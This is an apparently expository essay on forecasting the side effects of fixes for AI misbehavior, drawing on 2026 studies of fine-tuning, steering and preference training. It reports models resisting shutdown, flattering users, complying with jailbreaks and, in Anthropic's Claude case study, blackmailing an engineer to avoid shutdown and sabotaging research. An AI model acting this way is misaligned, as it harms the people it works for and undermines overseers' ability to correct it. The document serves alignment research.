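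The true cause may also be missing from the table. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports on models that were made misaligned through narrow training and then retrained to reverse it. A handful of good examples seemed to undo the damage almost at once. Most of this effect came from the lengths of the responses in the training data, though it could have been read as a sign of a shallow change or of a model that returns easily to its old character. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the content, the models went back and forth between misaligned and aligned over repeated rounds of training. Length could also affect the results of the flattery fix if the frank appraisals are much shorter than the model's usual answers. Shorter answers leave less room for praise, for remarks about a human past and for agreement with the user's opinions, so the measurements in three rows could fall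 for a reason that isn't in any column.

Investigators can make such surprises rarer by spending more time listing rival diagnoses. *Model Incrimination* describes a protocol for deciding whether a worrying action came from malign intent, and its first step is to generate hypotheses. Automated tools can help too. Murray and colleagues' software for tracing Tülu 3's behavior searches the training data for responses like the unwanted one and counts the features their prompts share. It found the connection between formal vocabulary and code.

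No list of diagnoses will be complete, so the table should have one more column, for "none of these." Nobody can derive predictions from an unknown cause, so this column should spread its probability widely, for example a third each to a fall, no real change and a rise. It will do worse than any diagnosis that predicts well. But if admissions of error fall by 15 points, a result to which every named diagnosis gave a very low probability, "none of these" will gain on all of them. The investigators then have to write a new diagnosis. Since they will base it on the fall in admissions, that result can't count as evidence for it, and they will need to test it on a new fix or new behaviors.

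## How accurately side effects can be forecast

The probabilities in the table above are made up, and investigators filling in a real table will need a better basis for theirs. If supporters of a diagnosis give a rise in admitted errors a 70% chance, about seven in ten of the changes they rate at 70% should happen. Whether they do depends on how well anyone can forecast the effects of training on behaviors it doesn't target.

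Several groups measured this in 2026, mostly by asking forecasters which behaviors a given set of training examples would change. This is simpler than what the method requires, because the forecasters did not have to reason from a proposed cause. Nearly all the forecasts also concerned behaviors that training adds, whereas a fix removes one. The results still show roughly how precise a cell can be. They also show that a forecaster can score well by knowing which behaviors change under almost any training, which does not help distinguish one diagnosis from another.

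### Reading the training data

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, asked 25 machine-learning researchers to predict how fine-tuning on each dataset they were shown would change a model. Each of the 64 datasets had about 150 examples and increased at least one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown, acting distressed or talking as if it were the nineteenth century. Participants saw ten examples from a dataset, could open the rest, and picked one behavior from the list. Four people failed an attention check, which left 168 predictions from 21 researchers.

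In 21% of cases, they correctly named the behavior that the dataset was meant to induce, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. That is about 35 correct answers, compared with 21 expected from guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier language model, was right 57% of the time.

After the study, Ye and colleagues found that many datasets induced more than one of the eight behaviors, so they also scored the guesses more generously, accepting any behavior the dataset induced. By this measure the researchers were right in 63% of trials and the model in 86%, but random guessing would be right in 50%.

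When the model missed the intended behavior, it usually answered that the dataset would make a model resist shutdown. That was true of 67% of the datasets, so someone who gave this answer every time, without reading any examples, would have been right more often than the researchers. Ye and colleagues suspect the effect was so common because fine-tuning on their data made models more willing to engage with the shutdown questions, which the original models often met with disclaimers or stock refusals.

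Such a forecast is accurate but doesn't help distinguish between diagnoses, like the rows of the flattery table on which all five agree. The 57% figure is more relevant to the method because it counts only the cases where the model connected a dataset to its specific effect.

These figures may understate what careful investigators could do. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets with effects that readers would not expect, and their participants spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each trial. The participants' accuracy also rose with their stated confidence, so they had some sense of when they were guessing. But some of the datasets did not produce the same effect when the researchers repeated the training, which limits even careful forecasts.

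The same dataset often has the same effect on different models, which is encouraging for forecasting from data. Ye and colleagues found their datasets by testing them on a single small model, then fine-tuned five other models on each of the 6,575 datasets. For 72% of the datasets, the intended behavior increased in all five. The effects that were hardest to foresee carried over less often. When three AI auditors had all failed to identify the behavior, 53% of datasets affected every model, compared with 84% when the auditors had identified it.

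Choosing from a list is easier than filling in a prediction table, because the forecaster knows that something on the list will change. To fill in a cell of the table, the forecaster must judge whether one particular behavior will change at all, and often it won't. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 5,000 questions of this harder kind, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure such as deception and sycophancy. Each question asked whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a given failure by a statistically significant amount, and by more than harmless fine-tuning usually shifts that model.

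GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done well with the list, was right 48.8% of the time on a test set split evenly between yes and no cases, where guessing gives 50%. Chen and colleagues also report AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared than to a randomly chosen case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Seventeen frontier models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models asked to forecast changes in themselves scored 0.448.

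The researchers then built a better forecaster from four measurements they could take before training: how often the failure had appeared in earlier training runs, how often the model already showed it, how coherently the dataset pushed toward it, and how broadly the dataset pushed toward misbehavior of any kind. An AI auditor read the dataset and scored the last two, and a simple formula fitted to earlier runs turned all four into a probability. On new datasets, and on models more capable than any used to fit the formula, the forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801.

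Nearly all of that accuracy came from the breadth score, which is the same for all sixteen failures in a given dataset. It predicts well how many failures will appear (correlation 0.79), but not which ones. It depends only on the training data, so it is also the same whatever caused the model's original problem. Investigators could use a forecast like this, or distance from the training examples, as a baseline and credit a diagnosis only where it predicts better.

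When Chen and colleagues gave their measurements to GPT-5.6 Sol and let it combine them, it ranked the cases almost as well as the formula did, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its probabilities were much worse. Its Brier score, the average squared distance between the probabilities and the outcomes, was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the formula (lower is better). Failures appeared in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster who wrote 22% every time would have scored about 0.17, better than the model. Investigators who ask a model to help with a table should therefore trust its ordering of the rows more than its percentages, which they can correct against the results of earlier fixes.

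The benchmark is of limited use here because it counts only increases in a failure, so it contains no forecasts of the decreases that a fix should cause. It also measures failures with multiple-choice questions, which Chen and colleagues treat as a stand-in for what models do in open conversation.

### How far a behavior spreads

A forecast that a behavior will change is less useful than a forecast of how much. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a rule that supplies an amount. It connects how often a model shows a behavior in the domain it was trained on (in-domain, or ID) with how often it shows the same behavior in another domain (out-of-domain, or OOD):

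$$z_{\text{OOD}} = a + b\,z_{\text{ID}}$$

Here $z$ is the inverse normal of the rate, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. A rate of 50% gives a $z$ of 0, 16% gives about −1, and 2% gives about −2. The conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where rates are close to their limits. The slope $b$ measures how strongly the behavior carries over, and $a$ shifts the line up or down.

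The researchers fine-tuned five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, either to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or to be sycophantic by agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs about law or medicine. They varied the learning rate and other settings so that the models learned these traits to very different degrees. They then tested each model on subjects outside its training, such as cooking or home repair for unsafe advice, and finance for sycophancy.

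For each pair of subjects, the results from all five models fell close to a single line. The line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the results ($R^2 \geq 0.9$) for all 14 pairs in the main comparison. Settings that usually affect how well a model generalizes, such as weight decay, mostly moved models along the line without changing its slope.

As an example of using the rule to fill in a prediction table, suppose that earlier runs gave $a = -0.5$ and $b = 0.6$ for a pair of subjects, and that a fix cuts the misbehavior from 40% to 10% in the subject it trains on. These rates have $z$-values of −0.25 and −1.28, which the rule turns into −0.65 and −1.27, or rates of about 26% and 10%. The misbehavior in the other subject should therefore fall from about 26% to 10%, unless the cause is confined to the trained subject, in which case it should stay at about 26%.

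Investigators cannot know in advance whether the fix will bring the trained subject's rate down to exactly 10%. They can instead write the formula into the cell, with $a$ and $b$ already fixed, and fill in the measured rate afterwards.

The 16-point gap between the two predictions matters less than it seems to, because the rule's typical error on new models was about 10 percentage points for both traits, once converted back to rates. Mukherjee and colleagues tested the rule by fitting each line to four of the five models and predicting the fifth. The median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. An $R^2$ of 0 means the line did no better than the new model's own average, and 7 of the 50 tests for unsafe advice scored below 0.

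Investigators can remove part of that error by measuring the other subject before the fix, because they then know where the model starts and need the rule only for the change. They still depend on the slope, and a slope borrowed from other models can be quite wrong. When the researchers trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. With a slope of 0.16, the same fix would lower the rate elsewhere from 26% to only about 21%. That drop is at the edge of the 5-point margin that the flattery table uses for "stays," so investigators who had borrowed their slope from the other models might wrongly conclude that the cause was confined.

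Lines fitted to a single model's runs matched the data more closely, with a median $R^2$ of 0.93 for unsafe advice and 0.97 for sycophancy. Developers with the resources should therefore estimate the slope on copies of the model they are trying to repair.

The slope also depends on which part of the network the training changes. Unsafe medical advice carried over to home repair with a slope of 0.37 when training updated only the last three layers, compared with 0.63 when it updated only the first three. In pairs of runs that gave unsafe advice at similar rates in the trained subject, all at least 50%, the rate in other subjects was typically 28 points lower when the updates were in the last layers. A narrow side effect may therefore reflect where the fix acted rather than what caused the problem, so the slope used for a forecast has to come from the same kind of training as the fix.

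For sycophancy, by contrast, the line was close to $z_{\text{OOD}} = z_{\text{ID}}$ whichever layers the researchers trained, so a model that agreed with mistaken beliefs about law did so about as often when the subject was finance or sport. If the same held for the flattering model, a fall from 60% to 20% on poems should come with a fall of about 40 points on business plans. No change on business plans would be far outside the typical error and would be strong evidence against any diagnosis that implies the flattery spreads across subjects.

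However, most of the diagnoses predict this spread between subjects. In these tests the subject changed, but a user always stated a belief and hoped for agreement. The effects of rewarding a model for approving whatever users offer would spread from law to finance, and so would the effects of an agreeable character. Only the row on admitting errors separates those two diagnoses, and the rule does not cover it because admitting errors is a different behavior.

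A more basic limitation is that Mukherjee and colleagues measured the rule while training traits into models, not while training them out. When training installs a trait, its rates inside and outside the trained domain both start near zero and rise together. They might not fall together during a fix. The frank appraisals could teach the flattering model to be honest about poems and leave it just as agreeable on subjects they never mention, even if a single cause produced the behavior in both. Until somebody measures the rule during removal, a forecast based on it should have wider margins than the 10 points that Mukherjee and colleagues found.

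### Forecasts from inside the model

The forecasts so far need only the training data or the model's outputs. For developers who can also read a model's activations, several methods try to use them to predict what training will do.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, forecast the effects of fine-tuning without training the model. They ran the model on the candidate training examples, averaged its activations at the end of each one, and added this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions. If the training data contain a hidden bias toward some behavior, the average should contain it too, and adding it should shift the model's answers in the same direction as training would. On one model this took about 450 seconds of computing time, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for fine-tuning.

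They tested the method on datasets that look harmless but change a model's preferences. These are the results for the model Qwen3-14B, measured as how often it named the entity when asked about its favorite animal, place or leader:

| Favorite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
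| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. The method got the direction right for Reagan but missed most of the effect, and for New York City it predicted a rise, but the rate fell sharply. A different model, Qwen2.5-32B, chose pandas 63.4% of the time after training, compared with a prediction of 23.2%.

Some predictions may be too low because adding a direction to an untrained model cannot imitate a very large effect of training. The size of the shift depends on how strongly the researchers add the average activations, and beyond a certain strength the model's output became repetitive nonsense. In the Reagan case, the predicted rate peaked at about 21% in one set of trials and then fell. The method can also predict too large a shift. Training Qwen3-14B on ordinary instructions with no safety content raised its rate of unsafe answers from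 40.75% to 44.85%, but the method predicted 52.1%.

Wang and colleagues reported the best result from a range of strengths, but a forecaster who does not yet know the outcome has no sure way to pick the best strength. *Where do LLM values come from* points out that the method also requires knowing in advance which behavior to test for. This matters less for a prediction table, since its rows already list the behaviors. But the table needs the size of each change as well as its direction, and the method does not yet predict size reliably.

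A related idea is to look for a direction in the activations that goes with a trait, often called a persona vector. Mukherjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which shifts toward such a direction helped predict changes in behavior, which is useful for forecasting the trait itself. To predict side effects, a developer might compare the directions of different traits. If the directions for "frank about users' work" and "admits errors" point roughly the same way, then in theory strengthening one trait should strengthen the other.

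Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, showed that this comparison is a poor guide to side effects. Activation steering shifts a model's activations along such a direction while it generates text. They steered three open models toward about fifty behaviors, one at a time and at several strengths, and had a separate model score the responses on 67 behaviors. The resulting matrix shows how steering toward each behavior affects the others. Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or roughly 22 to 33 for each steered behavior.

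Similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. One reason is that steering one behavior can affect a second differently from how steering the second affects the first. Steering the model Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose its uncertainty more, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where each behavior significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. The similarity of two directions is the same whichever one a developer steers, so it cannot correctly predict both effects when they differ. Likewise, evidence that training a model to admit errors reduces its flattery would not show that training it to flatter less makes it admit more errors.

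Ong and colleagues' own method uses one or two thousand ordinary responses to learn how activations at one layer relate to activations a few layers later, and which later activations accompany each behavior. It can then calculate how adding a steering direction will change the later activations, and which behaviors this will strengthen or suppress. Among the tenth of side effects it ranked highest, the method correctly predicted whether the behavior would strengthen or weaken in 68% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right in 50% to 58%.

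This is a real improvement, but well short of the 90% reported in some cells of the flattery table. The method's ranking of side effects also correlated only loosely with the measured ranking, at 0.27 to 0.39. Measurement noise cannot explain most of the gap, because two halves of the measurements correlated at 0.79 or better.

Predicting the size of side effects was a separate problem. The researchers could identify the largest ones more accurately by ignoring what they were steering and ranking behaviors by how much each one usually responds. A single pattern, running from elaborate answers with more explanation and initiative to terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the whole matrix. A diagnosis that predicts shorter and less explanatory answers after a fix would therefore often be right, for the same reason that "resists shutdown" was a successful answer in Ye and colleagues'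 study.

Ong and colleagues forecast the side effects of steering a new behavior most accurately by finding the most similar behavior they had already steered and copying its measured side effects. These forecasts had correlations of 0.47 to 0.52 with the actual side effects. The result may not carry over to fine-tuning, which differs from steering. But it suggests that developers should keep the complete before-and-after results of every fix, because the side effects of a similar past fix may be a better guide than a calculation from the model's activations.

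### Predicting what preference data teach

The forecasts made before training that best matched the results come from preference training. This method uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the model more likely to write responses like the better one. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) looked for the concepts that distinguish the preferred responses from the rejected ones, since training should strengthen those concepts.

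The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable kind of text. They grouped features that tend to occur together and measured which groups were more active in the preferred responses. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a preference dataset used for the open model Olmo 3, and compared its responses before and after training.

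The forecast changes matched the actual ones with an $R^2$ of 0.9 when the researchers looked for features across the whole dataset. $R^2$ fell to 0.58 when they forecast how responses to one kind of prompt would change. They expected the drop because many of the prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data and had little influence on the model. With these narrower forecasts, they still found some odd behaviors that increased after training, such as going along with users' speculative physics theories and adding links to answers on sensitive topics.

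The forecast for the whole dataset probably did so well because the task is easier. The preferred responses demonstrate the behaviors that training strengthens, and the researchers measured the changes on prompts from the same dataset. The result shows that one can tell what a preference dataset teaches by examining it. It is weaker evidence that one can predict changes in behaviors the dataset does not contain, which are the changes rival diagnoses tend to disagree about.

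The technique could still help with the flattery fix. Developers could pair each of the 2,000 frank appraisals with the old model's flattering answer to the same request and see which features separate the two. If the frank answers are also shorter or less friendly, the developers would know before training that the fix teaches these traits too. They could then add rows for these traits, or rewrite the appraisals so that only the honesty differs.

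The method also found behaviors that nobody would have thought to put in a table. Ai2, which develops Olmo, published an account of the work in September 2026. Its strangest example is a cluster of fan-fiction requests in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Preference training made Olmo more willing to write such stories. No plausible diagnosis would have predicted this, so tests limited to the behaviors that the diagnoses mention would have missed it.

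### Forecasting a repair

There is less evidence on repairs. Preference training on Dolci improved Olmo's general abilities but also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, for example when a user presented them as fiction. According to Ai2, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, traced part of this change to training pairs in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one did not. They then tested targeted changes meant to reduce the harmful compliance without losing the improvements. Ai2 publishes Olmo's training data, training recipes and intermediate versions, so the researchers could change one component and compare the result with the official model. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* presents this as a general way to find unwanted effects before training, trace them to the responsible data and prevent them.

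Bhalla and colleagues ran a more controlled test by planting the cause themselves. They rewrote the training responses for 5% of prompts to show a trait such as cheerfulness, overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins, and the model learned it. They then repeated the preference training with one of several countermeasures, such as subtracting a score for the trait from the reward, or adding a prompt that asked for the trait during training so that the model would be less likely to adopt it in general. Most of these reduced the trait substantially. Deleting the words that expressed the trait worked less well for broad traits like cheerfulness, which are not confined to a few words.

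Forecasts of a repair's effects are much less dependable when the cause of the problem is unknown. Chen and colleagues used their forecaster to choose which examples to delete from UltraChat, a real dataset of conversations. On their multiple-choice tests, models trained on the remaining examples became less misaligned than models trained on the full dataset. But deleting the same number of examples at random sometimes worked about as well, and in simulated conversations with GPT-4.1 the benefit was too small to distinguish from noise.

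Rosser and Lee ran a test of the same kind. They scored each of 25,000 training examples by how much it was likely to contribute to a behavior, using several methods, including an AI judge and variants of Goodfire's technique. They then deleted the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and compared the result with random deletion. Each deletion amounted to a forecast that the behavior would decrease, but most traits barely changed after the removal of examples that displayed them.

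These experiments deleted data and retrained the model, whereas the flattery fix adds new examples to a finished model, so the failures may not carry over exactly. The experiments still suggest that we should be less confident when predicting that a fix will reduce a behavior than when predicting that training will increase it, even if the same reasoning supports both predictions. In the flattery table, supporters of the reward diagnosis gave a 65% chance that the model would agree less with mistaken opinions, and supporters of the agreeable-character diagnosis gave 80%. Unless they have seen a similar fix have this effect, both groups should probably move their estimates closer to what they would expect from any fine-tuning.

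## Choosing a fix that separates the diagnoses

Developers usually want the fix that removes the most misbehavior for the least money. Fixes that do this equally well can still differ greatly in what they reveal about the cause.

Investigators can learn from a fix without releasing it. They can apply a different fix to each of several copies of the model, compare the side effects, and release whichever copy behaves best. The table lists five kinds of fix, with an example of each for the flattering model.

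| Fix | Example | What it separates best |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an instruction | A system prompt explaining that users who ask for an opinion want to hear about faults | Misreading from a rewarded habit or a cue |
| Training on the failing cases | 2,000 frank appraisals of users' work | An agreeable character from narrower causes |
| Training on distant data | 2,000 conversations that advise users to be honest with their friends | An agreeable character from narrower causes, with the flattery itself as evidence |
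| Removing suspected data or a suspected reward and retraining | Repeating post-training without the tutoring dataset | The suspected cause from all the others |
| Steering | Subtracting an "agreeable" direction from the model's activations | An agreeable character from narrower causes, but weakly |

### What each fix can reveal

An instruction is easy to add, and what it tests depends on its wording. A model might obey the order "Do not praise weak work" whatever had caused the flattery. A sentence explaining that users want to hear about faults only gives the model information, so it should help most if the model had misread the request. A habit tied to a phrase in the user's message, or one that was rewarded, should mostly survive the explanation. If flattery falls to 20% after the explanation, that favors misreading over both kinds of habit. It favors misreading less strongly over an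 agreeable character, because a model with that character might respond to the explanation as readily as Gemini followed clear instructions in Google DeepMind's shutdown experiments.

Instructions also wear off, whatever the cause of the problem. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, gave small open models a safety instruction and then tested it with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. When they put long stretches of unrelated text from old books between the instruction and the jailbreak, the protection faded, and eventually the models did worse than with no instruction. If flattery returns late in a long conversation, its return is therefore weak evidence about what caused it.

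Training on the failing cases fixes the target failure under nearly every diagnosis, so only the side effects in the other rows can separate the diagnoses. Those side effects can mislead if the examples also teach the model to find fault with good work or to write less. If no other behavior changes, either the cause or the training may have been narrow.

Training on data unlike the cases where the model flatters users can help separate the diagnoses, because they predict different effects on the flattery itself. Suppose the training data consists of 2,000 conversations in which users ask whether to tell a friend that his novel is dull, and the assistant recommends tactful honesty but never appraises anyone's work. If the flattery comes from an agreeable character, this training should weaken that character and reduce the flattery. If the model learned to praise whatever follows "I've been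 working on this," the flattery rate should stay near 60%.

A result of no change could mean that the cause is confined or that the training was too weak to reach it. The battery therefore needs a behavior that the new data should change under any diagnosis, such as the model's advice about friendship. If even that hardly changes, the experiment has failed and is not evidence against any diagnosis. A fall in flattery is also ambiguous. Hahm and colleagues showed that pretraining can link two traits, so training on honest advice might make a model's appraisals franker even if a reward had taught it to flatter.

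Retraining without the suspected cause is the most direct test of how a model came to misbehave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that models misbehave partly because their pretraining data describe so many misbehaving AIs. They pretrained one model of 6.9 billion parameters on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, replacing the missing documents with repeats of others to keep the amount of training equal. In scenarios about AI risk with two possible actions, the ordinary model chose the bad one 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%.

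That is good evidence that the removed text was part of the cause but not all of it. A third model was trained on all the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AIs behaving well, and it picked the bad action only 9% of the time. Adding good examples was a much better fix, but it would have helped whether or not the bad examples were part of the cause, so it is weaker evidence about the cause.

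Each of these retraining runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor, for a model far smaller than a commercial chatbot. Removing a dataset also removes whatever else it taught. If the tutoring dataset taught patience as well as praise, the retrained model may be curt, and that side effect would appear even if the dataset had nothing to do with the flattery. Testing a suspected reward requires retraining too, starting from a version of the model saved before the reward took effect, because later training with a corrected reward does not reliably remove a habit.

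Steering takes little compute, and its strength is adjustable. Investigators can subtract an "agreeable" direction at five strengths and see whether flattery, agreement with mistaken opinions and concealment of errors fall together at each one. But steering changes many behaviors together, so a joint fall may not separate the diagnoses. Ong and colleagues found that a single pattern, ranging from elaborate to terse answers, accounted for most of the side effects they measured.

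The side effects of steering are also mostly bad. *SteeringSafety* (2025) covers 990 changes in behaviors that steering did not target, across three models and five methods. Of these, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and the rest were zero. The harmful changes tended to be larger, making up 84.3% of the total squared change. Even if an agreeable direction explained the flattery, subtracting it would probably do some damage unrelated to agreeableness.

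### A control arm

Some side effects come from training itself, whatever the examples contain. The best-known is a loss of safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples and tested them on harmful requests from a standard benchmark. More than 52% of the harmful requests succeeded, even when the researchers chose the examples whose training updates conflicted least with the models' safety behavior.

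In a before-and-after comparison, such changes would count as evidence for whichever diagnosis predicted them. A control arm avoids this by giving a second copy of the model the same amount of training on neutral content. For the flattering model, the neutral content might be 2,000 conversations in which users share the same poems and business plans but ask for a title or a spelling check. The answers should match the frank appraisals in length, format and warmth.

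Suppose admissions of error rise from 40% to 58% after the frank appraisals, but also rise to 49% in the control arm. Only 9 points of the rise are then due to the frankness. Supporters of the agreeable-character diagnosis predicted a rise of at least 10 points, and supporters of the reward diagnosis predicted at most 5, so the result fits neither prediction. Without the control arm, the full 18-point rise would have clearly favored the agreeable-character diagnosis.

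Lowet and Kurzeja built a control of this kind. They used one pipeline to generate two sets of about 18,000 documents, each containing advice conversations and stories about an AI. One set followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave. The other followed a handbook on careful work that didn't discuss values. They trained an adapter, a small group of added parameters that changes a model's behavior, on each set.

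Jailbreaks succeeded more often against models with the control adapter than against the original models, and the control models also refused far fewer harmless requests. A comparison with the original model therefore understated the effect of the constitution. The constitution adapter raised the rate of resisting multi-turn jailbreaks by about 15 points over the original model. When the researchers subtracted the control adapter from it, which removes the effects common to both, the gain was about 30 points. These figures come from a model with 4 billion parameters, and the effects in three other model families were somewhat smaller and less consistent.

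Neutral content can itself weaken safety, so it is hard to choose. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work in which harmless examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to weaken safety the most. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a study in which training on harmless examples, selected for their resemblance to harmful ones inside the model, degraded safety. Developers with enough resources should run two control arms with different neutral content. If the two differ by 8 points on some behavior, a predicted change of 10 points in that behavior is too small to mean much.

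Neutral training can also reduce the target behavior. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then trained it on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Bad answers to the usual test questions nearly disappeared. With a system prompt asking for answers in the form of Python code, as in the original training, they were about ten times as common as without it, at 0.41%. If the control arm also removes most of the flattery, the fix can't have depended much on the frankness of the appraisals. Developers also need to test for the target behavior on prompts that resemble its suspected cause, since it may persist only on those.

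Other kinds of fix need other controls. The natural control for an added instruction is an irrelevant instruction of the same length. For deleting examples, it is deleting the same number at random, as Rosser and Lee did. For steering, it is steering in a random direction with the same strength.

### The Claude blackmail case

In 2025 Anthropic reported that its own models and those of other companies sometimes chose blackmail in a fictional scenario. A model working through a company's email found a plan to shut it down and threatened to reveal an engineer's affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause in its Claude 4 models.

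The investigation began with three hypotheses about the cause of the behavior. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally rewarded it. Training for other abilities, such as coding, might have generalized badly. Or safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats, might not have covered situations like the test, in which the model acted through tools. In that case, the model would have treated the scenario as a dramatic story and done what it had learned in pretraining to expect of an AI in such a story.

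The researchers tried several fixes on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. They started with near-copies of the tests, about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation. This lowered the rate only to 15%.

They then generated new responses to such scenarios under an extra instruction about values, and deleted the instruction before training. In these responses the assistant still resisted the temptation, but was more likely to explain why. Training on the best of these sets lowered the rate to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much data, about 85 million tokens (words or fragments of words), lowered it to about 1%.

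Training on near-copies solved the problem by the usual standard, but it did not reduce misbehavior in held-out audits, in which an automated system probes a model for many other kinds of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on near-copies, showed the same pattern. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the near-copies.

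The distant fix was a set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The assistant is never tempted and never uses a tool. Training on three million tokens of these conversations matched the best result from the near-copies, which took 28 times as much data. The resulting model also scored best among the experimental models on the audits' overall measure of misbehavior.

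Most of the improvement came from the quality of the advice rather than its distance from the test. To produce the advice, Claude drafted a response to each dilemma and then rewrote it to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the model misbehaved in 19% of runs, hardly better than with no fix, even though the unrevised drafts resembled the tests no more than the rewritten advice did.

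This comparison shows that two fixes can score the same on the target and differ in their side effects. Its implications for the cause are less clear, and Kutasov and colleagues rely on further evidence to conclude that the gap was largely responsible.

Part of the argument for a gap in training is that better safety data reduced the misbehavior. Documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, added before the chat training to change what the model expected of AIs, also reduced it. Both results are likely if there was a gap, but they are also likely if a bad reward caused the blackmail, because strong enough training in good conduct can outweigh a bad incentive. The results therefore do little to separate the hypotheses.

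The argument from reinforcement learning (RL) is better because it includes a result that could have gone the other way. If rewards had taught Claude to misbehave, more training on those rewards should have made its behavior worse. Four versions of a smaller, Haiku-class model, three of them already trained on the constitution documents, went through RL. Alignment kept improving, even in the version that had not been trained on the documents.

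However, this RL run used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, which the researchers chose as most likely to reduce misbehavior. If those tasks resembled the ones used for Claude 4, the result is evidence against the idea that harmlessness training rewarded blackmail. It is little evidence against the idea that training in coding or other abilities generalized badly, because the run included none. A direct test would repeat RL with and without the suspected tasks, which Kutasov and colleagues say is how they usually check whether a particular task caused a problem.

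Another finding more clearly favors a gap in safety training. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves, so a different name should move it back toward what it learned about AIs in general during pretraining. An accidental reward would have taught the bad behavior under the name Claude, so a new name should have made no difference or reduced the sabotage. But a new name would also increase sabotage if ability training had caused the problem and safety training had suppressed it only in Claude.

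The researchers also added descriptions of tools the model never needed and more varied system prompts to the RL tasks, but left the users' requests unchanged. The model then improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests. The gap hypothesis predicts this, since the tool descriptions make safety training look more like the situations it had missed, and neither rival diagnosis gives much reason to expect it. The improvement was small but significant, and the more varied system prompts may have caused some of it.

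The gap has the most support of the three hypotheses. The claim that it is "largely responsible" is plausible, but depends on ruling out bad generalization from ability training, which the experiments tested least.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar attempt to change a model's expectations of AIs, with less encouraging results. The researchers used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Between pretraining and post-training, they trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, taken from Tice and colleagues' collection. They trained a second on the same number of documents about AIs that behave badly, and the third skipped this step. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

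On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On a varied set of chat tests, the copies trained on documents about good AIs and bad AIs mostly scored about the same, and both scored at least as well as the copy trained on neither. Averaged across tests where the model used tools, the three were indistinguishable. The researchers suggest that training on documents about AI misbehavior of any kind may make the subject more salient to a model.

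Kutasov and colleagues compared their story-trained Claude model with one that wasn't trained on the stories, so some of the gain might have come from training on so much text about AI conduct, and not from the good example in the stories. Lowet and Kurzeja's control makes this less likely, since their documents about a careful but value-free AI made models less safe. But they used much smaller models and measured different behaviors, so it would still be worth training a Claude model on AI stories that have no moral lesson.

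OpenAI's study also provides evidence on the hypothesis that Anthropic tested least, that ability training contributes to misbehavior. Scores on the chat tests generally improved as OpenAI's model practiced mathematics and coding, which suggests that ability training does not usually make a model behave worse. The one exception was the blackmail test, which measures the behavior that Anthropic was trying to explain. This is only a hint, because OpenAI used a different model with different training data, but it is a reason not to dismiss ability training as a cause.

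### Changing what a behavior means

The near-copy experiments kept the assistant's actions the same and changed the reasons it gave. Researchers can go further by keeping the assistant's answers identical and changing the request, so that the same behavior implies something different about the assistant. This separates diagnoses cleanly because the two sets of training data match in length, format and style.

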